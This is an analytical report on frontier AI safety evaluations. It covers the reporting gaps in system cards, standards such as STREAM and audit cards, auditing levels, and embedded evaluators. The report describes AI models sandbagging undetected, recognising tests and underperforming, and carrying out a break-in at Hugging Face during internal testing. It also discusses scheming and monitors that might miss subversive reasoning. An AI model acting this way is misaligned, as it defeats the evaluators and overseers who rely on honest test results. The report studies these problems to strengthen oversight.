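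OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of Astra without safeguards. They concluded that the model "shows weakness" at this. This bears directly on the Critical threshold, but OpenAI published only their conclusion because it thinks that publishing the findings could draw attention to dangerous ideas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating but is not confident, partly because the model may recognise tests and underperform on them. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio also tested a version without safeguards, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) offers some support for OpenAI's assessment. It found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in ability, but this comparison does not show how far Astra is from the Critical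 threshold.

OpenAI's reasoning about hacking has improved more. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) explained that those models were not Critical because they could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves, so readers knew what kind of result would change the rating. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and built a working exploit within twelve hours, and it rated the model Critical. It gave this rating even though Irregular, an outside security lab, had seen no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests.

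The same September card is less clear about whether Astra could speed up AI research, the nearest equivalent to Anthropic's old claim about software tasks. Astra scored 78.05 per cent on a test of finding bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments, which works out at 32 of 41. OpenAI says this is below its "indicative threshold" for High, but doesn't give a figure for the threshold when discussing the result. Two months later it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, and a reader of the September card would have had little idea how close the earlier model was to that rating.

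According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic was still using tasks of two to eight hours as a checkpoint for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states more plainly what would count against its conclusion by giving an 85 per cent mark on CoBench, but there is still no equivalent mark for CB-2.

Outsiders now have another problem with elicitation. In 2025 they could sometimes expose a weak set-up by building a better one, as METR's RE-Bench score suggests. But OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when told to, and Mowshowitz notes from GPT-6.2 Astra's card that it shows more signs of recognising tests. If a model underperforms because it recognises a test, an outsider with better tools may get the same low score as the developer.

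## The view that fuller reporting would make the claims checkable

OpenAI and Anthropic could have supplied much of the information missing from the o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cards by adding a few lines. For instance, OpenAI knew how it had prompted o3, and Anthropic could have counted how many programming problems Claude solved at least once in several attempts. On this view, the main problem is incomplete reporting, which a shared reporting standard can fix.

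*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites precedents for fuller reporting, including the CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials and reproducibility checklists in machine learning. It also attributes some of the gaps in model reports to honest mistakes, which are likely because several in-house teams and outside testers often contribute to one report under intense time pressure. A checklist is a good way to prevent accidental omissions. It is less effective when a developer would rather not publish something, though it at least makes the omission visible.

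### What STREAM asks for

McCaslin and colleagues published their standard, STREAM, in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. So far it covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) for chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 criteria cover which threat a test relates to, how the test was built and graded, how the model's abilities were elicited, how the model performed, how its scores compare with human scores, and how the developer interpreted the results. An assessor gives a report half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for meeting the stricter version.

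The minimum for elicitation is a list of methods, such as how the developer prompted the model and which tools it supplied. To earn the full point, the developer must describe them in detail and give the time or token limits, the sampling settings and, if possible, some of the prompts. A reader who knows the subject can then judge whether a better set-up would have raised the score.

Another criterion addresses Stein-Perlman's complaint that companies don't say what would change their minds. The developer has to name the scores that would suggest a dangerous ability is present or absent, justify them, and state whether it chose them before running the test. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample answer, science undergraduates score 60 per cent on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. A model that scores below that very probably lacks expert troubleshooting skill, because the test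 is much easier than the real work. A higher score is only weak evidence of danger and calls for more testing.

If a test plays no real part in the safety assessment, the developer can say so, much as OpenAI did in the GPT-6.2 card.

All of this has to be in the model report itself. If the paper introducing a test gives experts' scores but the model report omits them, the report fails that criterion. This means readers don't have to search elsewhere, but a report can do badly on STREAM even when the missing information is public.

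When details are too sensitive to publish, the developer can give them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement about them in its report. This is a sensible compromise, although readers then have to trust the independent party instead of checking for themselves. McCaslin and colleagues also concede that even a very detailed report may not let outsiders repeat every test, because some tests use private questions or private versions of a model.

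### Matching the test to the claim

STREAM leaves the choice of test set-up to the developer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) advises on that choice by matching three kinds of claim to three kinds of set-up.

| Claim | Suitable set-up | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The set-up, the budget, the cost, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in for the claimed ability |
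| One model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set chosen beforehand | The tasks, tools, scoring, harness, budget and known limitations |
| Safeguards can withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question | The safeguards, the method of attack, the harness, and the effort allowed |

A score can support one of these claims but not another. If Anthropic used the same set-up for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor on RE-Bench, the scores fairly compare the two models. But they are poor evidence of the most either could do, because METR got a much higher score with the older one.

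OpenAI also wants evaluators to explain how they checked for reward hacking, contamination, refusals, sandbagging and broken problems, such as tasks with missing files or wrong answer keys. It cites cases in which the harness, the budget or a check for reward hacking changed a result considerably. OpenAI says evaluators should describe a result as a lower bound if the model's score is still rising when their budget runs out.

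OpenAI suggests its own open-source tool, Codex CLI, as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents. Other developers might object that a harness built by OpenAI could suit OpenAI's models best. Readers can at least consider that possibility if the evaluators name the harness.

OpenAI addressed this advice to outside evaluators, but most of it applies equally to tests that developers run themselves. The company lists the details that future standards should require: the claim, the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for distorted scores. The list omits human scores and the result that would have changed the conclusion, so an evaluator could follow it fully without telling readers what score would have been worrying. OpenAI also leaves aside tests of misalignment, which it says need more work.

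### Who did the testing, and on what terms

If a developer shows its sensitive details to a third party, readers need to know who that is and how much it saw. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose recording this context either in a separate document or within a model report. Their card has six parts:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and for what purpose
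- how they did it
- what access, time, computing power and money they had
- how they came to be chosen, who paid them, and any conflicts of interest
- who reviewed the work, and where readers can send corrections

Throughout the card, evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Some of this context can change what a result means. A low hacking score, for example, is weak evidence about the underlying model if the tester had only the public version of Fable 5.1. A reader who doesn't know what access the tester had could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

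Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside testers. They gave each report 0, 1 or 2 for how thoroughly it covered each part of the card. The averages were 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection, payment and conflicts of interest. Seven reports gave some information on access and three gave some on selection or payment, but none earned a 2 for either. In those three, the details tended to concern the people who supplied human scores for comparison, not the main testers.

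The scale is coarse, and leaving out who paid for the tests matters more in an outsider's report, where readers may not know, than in a developer's own, where they already do. Of 21 laws, company policies and other governance documents of the time that Staufer and colleagues examined, only eight called for disclosure of selection and payment, and only two for disclosure of access and resources.

### A record for one score

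OpenAI's card for o3 gives a score of 59 per cent on a virology troubleshooting test, one of the four biology tests OpenAI used in deciding to rate the model below High. The record below combines fields from these proposals and shows how a reader of the card could use each entry.

| Field | Entry for o3 | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion it supports | o3 is below High in biology | Whether troubleshooting virology experiments has much to do with helping novices |
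| Score that would have counted against the conclusion | Not given | Nothing; 59 per cent could be reassuring or alarming |
| Number of questions | 350 | Roughly how far chance could have moved the score |
| Answer format | Multiple choice, with one answer to pick | Whether another tester used the same format |
| How the format affects difficulty | Not explained | Nothing; the models may be close to the highest score this version allows |
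| Example question | Not given | Nothing; the difficulty is hard to judge |
| Elicitation | No full account | Too little to repeat the test exactly or judge the effort |
| Margin of error | Not given | Can be estimated from the number of questions |
| Human score | 40 per cent on average | Whether the model did better than the people tested |
| Earlier model | o1, also 59 per cent | Whether the new model seems to have improved |

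Readers can easily fill some gaps from other entries. For example, a reader who knows that there were 350 questions can work out that the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, so o3's true rate on questions of this kind could lie between 54 and 64 per cent. But readers can't work out the missing threshold or the prompts this way.

The answer format turned out to matter most. Judging from the card, o3 seems no better at this work than o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to pick out all the correct answers to a question. When SecureBio tested both models this way, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti describe this case in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) and suggest that the models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version.

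OpenAI did state which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 card came out, so the company can't be blamed for ignoring it. But if OpenAI had added a sentence on how the easier format affected the score, readers would have known not to conclude that o3 had made no progress. This matters because OpenAI itself described o3 as close to the threshold. The harder test doesn't show that o3 was over the threshold, though, because nobody had said what score on either version would put it there.

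### Three reports compared with STREAM

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were published between April and June 2025, before the standard existed. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it was.

For most tests, two of the three analysts separately compared the report with the criteria and noted the passages they relied on. All three then discussed each judgement and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. One analyst made the initial assessment of the Gemini report alone. Before finalising the results, the analysts sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

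Of 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one of the three reports for at least one test, and eight of those were met in full. (The total is 23 rather than 28 probably because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading.) The reporting on any individual test met far fewer. OpenAI's o3 report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on correcting laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological threats. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

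For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Each company could have improved its report by adding what another had included.

Google DeepMind's report gave no human scores and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of these comparisons is uneven, because the virology experts had taken the harder version of the test. Still, readers would probably worry more about a model that matches experts than about one that is somewhat better than its predecessor.

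None of the three reports met any of the other seven criteria, even in part. They lacked, among other things, example questions, an adequate account of elicitation, and the results that would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic's report on Opus 4, for instance, describes a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but gives no sample question, so readers can't tell whether the questions call for simple facts or for planning, or how technical a good answer has to be. Reed and colleagues suggest printing one question with the dangerous parts removed, which would carry little risk of contaminating the test.

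Elicitation is harder to report publicly because the details could help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues therefore recommend that a third party see the full account and confirm that the developer followed good practice.

A developer may also have good reason not to decide in advance which results would change its conclusion, because it has to weigh many kinds of evidence together and may learn something while testing. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative set of results, which the developer could later revise. OpenAI already had internal "indicative thresholds" that it could have published.

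All three analysts had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that other people could reasonably grade some items differently. They graded only three reports, all on one kind of risk, and the sample is now old. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, but they did not measure this.

### Standard records for thousands of scores

STREAM requires someone to read each report closely. Two other projects, EvalCards and Evaluation Cards, try to put results into a common format that readers can read quickly.

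In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed a short card for reporting a model's results. They wanted readers to be able to repeat the tests, find and understand the results, and challenge the developer's claims. To support such challenges, they proposed a form for reporting errors, a named team to deal with them, and a published timetable for replies. A developer can follow the rest of a standard without giving readers any such way to get errors corrected.

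They then tried to fill in cards for three models from public documents. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they found 13 benchmark scores in a blog post and the developer documentation, but they could not establish the metric or prompting method for any of them, and they found no safety scores. For OLMo 2, an open model, the developer reported safety as a single average over six sets of questions, so readers couldn't see whether the model was weak on any particular risk.

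When Dhar and colleagues couldn't tell how a developer had prompted a model, they put the score in a column of their cards headed "Alternative Prompting". Someone who sees only the finished card might think the developer had used a special method, when nobody outside the company knew how it had prompted the model.

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) works on a much larger scale, with about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Its software combines scores from a shared repository with descriptions of benchmarks and models, then flags what is missing. It has one display for researchers and another in plain language, which might show a policymaker the warning "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

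Reuel and colleagues grouped results by model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5 per cent of the 50,461 combinations lacked at least one field required to repeat the result. For ordinary tests, the only required fields were the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers, and the maximum length of the output. Tests of agents also needed details such as the plan and limits of the evaluation, which were missing every time.

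Third parties left most of the basic fields in their records blank, and developers did worse. Across 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which both had reported results, third parties' records had 16.6 per cent of these fields filled in, compared with 0.0 per cent for developers' records.

Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2 per cent of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where more than one organisation had reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than the project's 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 groups (51.9 per cent). Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent. With fuller records, readers could at least look for differences in set-up that might explain such gaps.

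### What the counts cannot show

A blank in the collection doesn't prove that the tester withheld the information. The collection depends on contributions and automatic imports, and Reuel and colleagues say it doesn't cover all public reporting. If a developer gives the temperature in an appendix and a contributor copies only the score, the temperature will be missing from the record. One example in the paper is a score from a company called Writer for the model Kimi K2 Thinking. The record lists the harness and its version, but the settings section is empty, and a reader can't tell from the record whether Writer published the settings elsewhere.

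The same problem could explain the 0.0 per cent for developers. None of the 180 pairs had a temperature or an output limit in the developer's record. Developers may have omitted them all, or the importing process may have lost some. Someone would have to check the original reports for those 180 pairs to find out.

The two basic fields are also only a rough guide to whether anyone can repeat a test. If a record leaves either field blank, an outsider might still get much the same score by using the model's default settings. But a record with both fields filled in may lack the prompt, and without it the outsider might get a very different score.

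The figure of 98.2 per cent includes many results that only an outsider reported, so it is not the share of developers' claims that nobody else has tested. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 95.5 per cent of the models had results only from third parties. Results that came only from the developer were most common for tests of agents, at 15.1 per cent, and rare for safety benchmarks, at 0.8 per cent. The low figure for safety offers limited reassurance, because these are mostly results that someone has put into a public repository, and we can learn little from them about the private tests on which developers base their decisions about thresholds.

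Another headline finding from Reuel and colleagues is that the median benchmark had only 10.7 per cent of its documentation filled in, or three fields out of 28. But they had detailed descriptions, produced by another automatic tool, for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description scored 93 per cent for completeness and the others 11 per cent. The median therefore seems low because most benchmarks had no such description in the collection, regardless of what their designers had published.

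The software also makes matching errors. In a sample checked by hand, it identified the right benchmark 77.4 per cent of the time. It can report a disagreement that doesn't exist if it treats two different tests as one, or miss that two parties reported the same thing if it splits one test into two. The 5 per cent threshold also ignores chance, which can easily produce a larger gap on a short test.

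These problems cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the general finding. The places where people usually compare models seldom give enough detail to repeat the test behind a score.

### The fall in the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company as a whole, giving up to 100 points for disclosures about matters such as training data, computing power, testing and the use of its models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the 2025 average as 41. The exact figure was 40.69, which the paper's summary rounds down and the website rounds up.

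The two years' scores are not directly comparable because the researchers changed the indicators, made several of them stricter, and scored a different set of companies. Of the nine companies that appeared in both years, seven lost points. Mistral fell by 37, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14, while the other four fell by less than 10. The remaining two, IBM and Writer, rose significantly.

Companies also cooperated less. Of those contacted, 74 per cent agreed to submit a transparency report in 2024, compared with 30 per cent in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral prepared their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves. Some of the fall may therefore come from companies no longer answering the researchers' questions, which is also a loss of openness but differs from withdrawing information that was already public.

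Outsiders may still be unable to check the safety claims of a company with a high score. IBM came first with 95 points, but a company can earn many points by disclosing its energy use or the sources of its training data. On testing, which is more relevant here, Wan and colleagues found that companies published many evaluations, often without enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers had little basis for judging contamination. Anthropic's correction about ARC-AGI-1 in November 2025 shows that a developer can provide this information for at least some tests.

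### A full report of a poor test

McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet their standard, STREAM, even if its tests are highly flawed, because STREAM covers only the reporting. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a high score for completeness as proof of good testing. They try to prevent this by giving no grades or pass marks, but admit that they can't rule it out.

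Fuller reporting does help readers find flaws that can be detected from the report itself. Anthropic published the scores from its planning trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so anyone could work out that the scale left no room for a fivefold improvement. Readers could not have found this mistake if Anthropic had published only the verdict.

But a developer can report an item incorrectly, as Anthropic did when it described the grading of BenchCAD. A reader with a checklist would have marked that item as complete. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify whether disclosed information is accurate, and that other fields rely on formal scrutiny and sometimes legal action.

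An entry can also be accurate and still mislead. A developer may truthfully report that it looked for sandbagging and found none, even though the model was deliberately underperforming. GPT-6 Astra was able to underperform undetected when OpenAI pushed it to, so a report that no sandbagging was found is weaker evidence than it seems.

In the invented case at the start of this report, the developer could earn every point on STREAM for its test about failed experiments. It could print a sample question and its prompts, explain how it recruited the specialists, and set the pass mark before testing began. Readers would then know how the model scored 44 per cent. If the danger lay in helping a beginner with hands-on laboratory work, they would also see that fifty written questions couldn't measure it. Someone would still have to run a better test.

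## The view that only outsiders with inside access can verify the claims

Outsiders can write better tests for a public model, but developers also make claims that no test of that model can check. A company may have run a second test and left out the result, or given an unreleased version far wider permissions than any customer gets. A fuller report tells readers more about such matters but gives them no way to confirm it. On this view, someone independent has to examine the evidence inside the company.

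In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that mainly private auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security, compare its practices with relevant standards, and publish their conclusions. Much of the evidence would stay confidential, so readers would still have to trust the auditors, who would have seen the evidence and would have no stake in the model's release.

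### What other industries' auditors do

Financial auditors already read companies' private records and publish opinions that investors can rely on. Companies planning a merger let selected people study both companies' secrets in "clean rooms", which are isolated offices or computer systems. Brundage and colleagues conclude that developers could open their records to auditors without making them public.

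They also draw warnings from other industries. In their account, the Boeing 737 MAX disasters showed the danger of letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. Enron and Wirecard showed what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Even honest financial audits suffer from an "expectations gap", because the public thinks an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less.

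The comparison with accounting is weakest on standards. Accountants work to detailed rules, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria of that kind. An auditor checking OpenAI's biology rating for o3 would not have found a threshold in the system card, but could have asked OpenAI's staff for one.

### What an auditor would examine

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company: its models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. The audits would cover the risks of misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harm from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

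The main reason for this breadth is that a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the whole. An auditor might establish that the filters on a public model work well and never learn of an internal version without filters. The developer might connect the model to a new tool a week after the audit. Or the public product might be secure while thieves can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it without safeguards. Records of computing use could reveal a large training run that the developer had not mentioned.

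In the invented case of the 50 questions about failed experiments, an auditor could ask for every test the developer had run. If the developer had left out a 70 per cent score on another set of questions, the auditor would have a good chance of finding it, while a reader of the report would have almost none.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much they can establish, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They call their cost estimates highly uncertain.

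| Level | Time and cost | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
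| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions; interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, training data and detailed logs; authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
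| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; checks on the hardware; inspections at short notice | The company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon.

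At the two lower levels, the auditor assumes that the company is not lying, so these audits offer little to a reader who suspects fraud. But the faults that critics found in the 2025 reports look more like weak elicitation, missing reasons and convenient choices than fraud. An AAL-2 auditor would address those faults fairly directly by rerunning some of the tests and looking for cherry-picked results.

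Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to specify the model version and safeguards it depends on, and to lapse when the developer changes them.

### Apollo Research's case for working inside the company

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Its September 2026 post, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, gives three reasons why testing only the finished model is inadequate. Some of the worst risks may arise while the company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's models carried it out during internal testing, long before anyone would have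 tested a finished version.

Apollo concludes that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. An outsider who works inside a developer with this access is called an embedded evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea with METR's pilot at Anthropic, where METR found a monitoring flaw that it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's systems. A developer could build a copy of its systems for remote testers, but the testers would struggle to confirm that the copy matched the real systems, which change all the time.

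Apollo has an interest here, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the post. Its points about timing and procedures are still hard to dispute, because a test of the finished model can't show what earlier versions did or whether the company's monitors covered them. It is less clear that access solves models' recognition of tests, since developers have full access and still struggle with it. Apollo doesn't treat access as enough either, and warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation may "not amount to much" if evaluators lack resources or their findings carry little weight in decisions.

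### The industry's narrower version

Developers described a more modest role for outsiders in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Forum members bring in assessors "where appropriate" to complement, not replace, internal testing. Assessors may confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests or checking its reasoning. They may also test the model by different methods, or supply expertise and staff the developer lacks.

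Outside experts who only supply expertise aren't really checking a developer's claims. Virologists hired to write test questions may improve the questions, but that work doesn't include reviewing the developer's conclusion. A reader who sees outside experts mentioned in a system card needs to know whether they supplied expertise or reviewed the conclusion.

The developer also decides when to involve outsiders and how deeply. The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold. That saves scarce assessors for the models that matter most, but the developer's own tests determine how far from the threshold a model seems. If poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, the developer may never ask for the closer review that would expose the mistake.

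The Forum acknowledges that confirmation has limits. Assessors often struggle to get everything they need to repeat a test exactly, and even when they do, the answers vary by chance. Reviewing a test's design won't reveal errors in how someone ran it. Both points favour deeper access. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised such access in September 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's first pilots fall short of that promise.

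### Secrets, staff, money and delay

Developers worry that evaluators will leak their secrets. Evaluators who work on site may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to the review. Charnock and colleagues reply that remote access is also risky, because attackers can steal an evaluator's login details. On site, the company can supply the computers, log what evaluators do and check what they take away. It can also bar them from joining a competitor for a time, whereas ordinary employees can often move straight to a rival. US law places a similar restriction on some senior bank examiners, who must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

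Evaluators, like developers, have information they need to keep private. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a held-out test is useful only while its questions stay private. A developer that can watch the evaluator work may learn them. Brundage and colleagues describe software that keeps both sides' information private. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

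The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix quickly. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, says that established evaluators such as METR and Apollo already lack the time and access for rigorous testing. Charnock and colleagues admit that evaluators may have to take staff off other work, including tests before release. Apollo Research argues that it is more efficient for one outside group to apply its rare expertise on scheming at several developers than for each company to build its own team. For this to work, several developers would have to give the group access.

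Dependence on the company is a more serious problem. An evaluator who needs its permission or its money has a reason to go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues say payment must not depend on the findings, but that this is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for more work. In other fields, earning more than 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees from one client can count as a threat to independence. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven equal clients to keep each below 15 per cent, and there may not be many more than seven such developers. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit, and want research into ways of paying auditors that don't rely on the companies they audit.

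The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, adds that evaluators should keep editorial control and be protected from retaliation. Their funding should also continue if their findings are unflattering, though the signatories don't say who would provide it. Charnock and colleagues mention a possible concession, a clause letting the developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes, that could undo much of this. If developers used it whenever the findings were bad, the public would see mostly favourable reviews.

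Finally, reviews take time. An AAL-2 audit lasts months, while Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only three weeks after it published the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer continuous assessment, with a public report at least every quarter. Evaluators would already know the company's systems when a new model arrived, and the company wouldn't have to hold every release until they finished. But readers might learn of a problem weeks after the model came out.

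### Tests cannot prove that an ability is absent

Even if an independent auditor with full access finds that the developer ran its tests exactly as described, the developer's conclusion could still be wrong, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might succeed with better elicitation, and there is no principled way to tell when elicitation has reached the model's limit. Tests therefore give a lower bound on what a model can do, as OpenAI said of its o3 results, but never an upper bound.

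Their example is the hacking test on which other researchers raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5 to 100 per cent. The test covered one common type of software flaw. With a new harness, the model exploited 71 per cent of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. An auditor who reproduced the original test exactly would have confirmed the score of 5 per cent.

More attempts help, but only up to a point. If a model fails a task 300 times in a row, its true success rate in that set-up is probably below 1 per cent, assuming independent attempts. The result doesn't show how the model would perform in a different set-up, and even a very low success rate can matter. A model that succeeds on average once in 500 attempts has about a 55 per cent chance of failing all 300, but an attacker who tries 1,000 times has about an 86 per cent chance of at least one success.

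Barnett and Thiergart say that when a test doesn't reveal an ability, this is not strong evidence by itself that the ability is absent. How strong it is depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it. For example, an auditor might start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If the test finds nothing, that estimate falls to about 9 per cent if the test would reveal the ability 90 per cent of the time, but only to about 41 per cent if it would do so 30 per cent of the time.

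Inside access can improve an auditor's chance of finding out what a model can do, because the auditor can test a version without safety training or train the model further on the task. But nobody knows how good that chance is when the model can recognise a test and hide its ability. GPT-6 Astra sandbagged in OpenAI's tests without being detected, which suggests that the chance may be poor.

The problem is more manageable when the danger comes from people misusing a model, because testers then only have to get more capability out of it than an attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, especially against amateurs, though they doubted that tests in 2024 achieved it. Testers lose much of their advantage if someone steals the weights, so a claim about misuse depends partly on the company's security, which an auditor can inspect.

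There is no such yardstick for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester has managed to draw out. Further training can sometimes defeat deliberate underperformance, but only where people can supply examples of success, which they can't do for an undiscovered kind of attack. Apollo Research (2026) wants evaluators to examine the model's internals for this reason. This could avoid part of the objection, since Barnett and Thiergart write about tests that judge a model by its behaviour, but it would depend on how reliably evaluators could interpret what they found.

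The argument defeats any claim that a model cannot do something under any circumstances, or that it has no tendency to misbehave. It also defeats a forecast that the next model will be safe because this one shows no warning signs. Anthropic's claim that its models fall short of CB-2 holds only in a weaker form: capable testers with certain tools and a certain amount of time did not get that level of help. Brundage and colleagues word their sample AAL-1 conclusion similarly: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A higher assurance level would not prove that the ability is absent, because the hardware checks at AAL-4 could expose a hidden training run but not a hidden ability.

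This argument doesn't affect claims that a model can do something, or most claims about what the company did. An auditor can use records to check whether the company tested the model it released, reported all the results and followed its own rules. The argument also doesn't apply when a developer assumes the dangerous ability is present, as Anthropic does with CB-1, and relies on safeguards instead. But an auditor who tests those safeguards faces the same difficulty, because failing to break a filter doesn't prove that nobody can.

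Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about models subverting their developers, and an evaluator with inside access could verify some more fully than others. The evaluator could check from training records whether training rewarded subversion. Verifying that the model never attempted subversion during internal use would depend on the quality of the company's logs and the evaluator's ability to spot an attempt in them. To check that monitors would detect subversive reasoning, the evaluator could plant examples, although a model might reason in ways that the examples don't cover. The remaining claim is that strong tests "suggest" the model has no propensity for subversion, and even full access would not justify a stronger word than "suggest".

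## Whether stated limitations change the conclusions

No test measures everything a developer would like to know, and developers admit this in their reports. Such an admission is useful to a reader only if it affects the conclusion. Suppose a developer writes that its biology tests may not capture every risk, then gives the model the same rating it would have given without that caveat. The reader can't tell whether the developer's doubts are large enough to matter.

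### Limitations in scientific papers

Scientific papers have the same problem. Ioannidis (2007), in *Limitations are not properly acknowledged in the scientific literature*, searched the first 50 articles published in 2005 by each of eight journals for words that denote a limitation. Only 67 of the 400 articles (17 per cent) contained such a word about the authors' own work, while 289 contained "important" or a related word. Four abstracts contained the word "limitation", but none described a limitation of the work that materially affected its conclusions.

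A word search misses limitations that authors phrase in other ways. In *All That Glitters Isn't Gold* (2013), ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues had pairs of reviewers read 300 biomedical papers from 2007. The reviewers found limitations in 219 papers, but in 183 of those the papers' authors did not temper their conclusions. They did so in the other 36, or 12 per cent of the 300.

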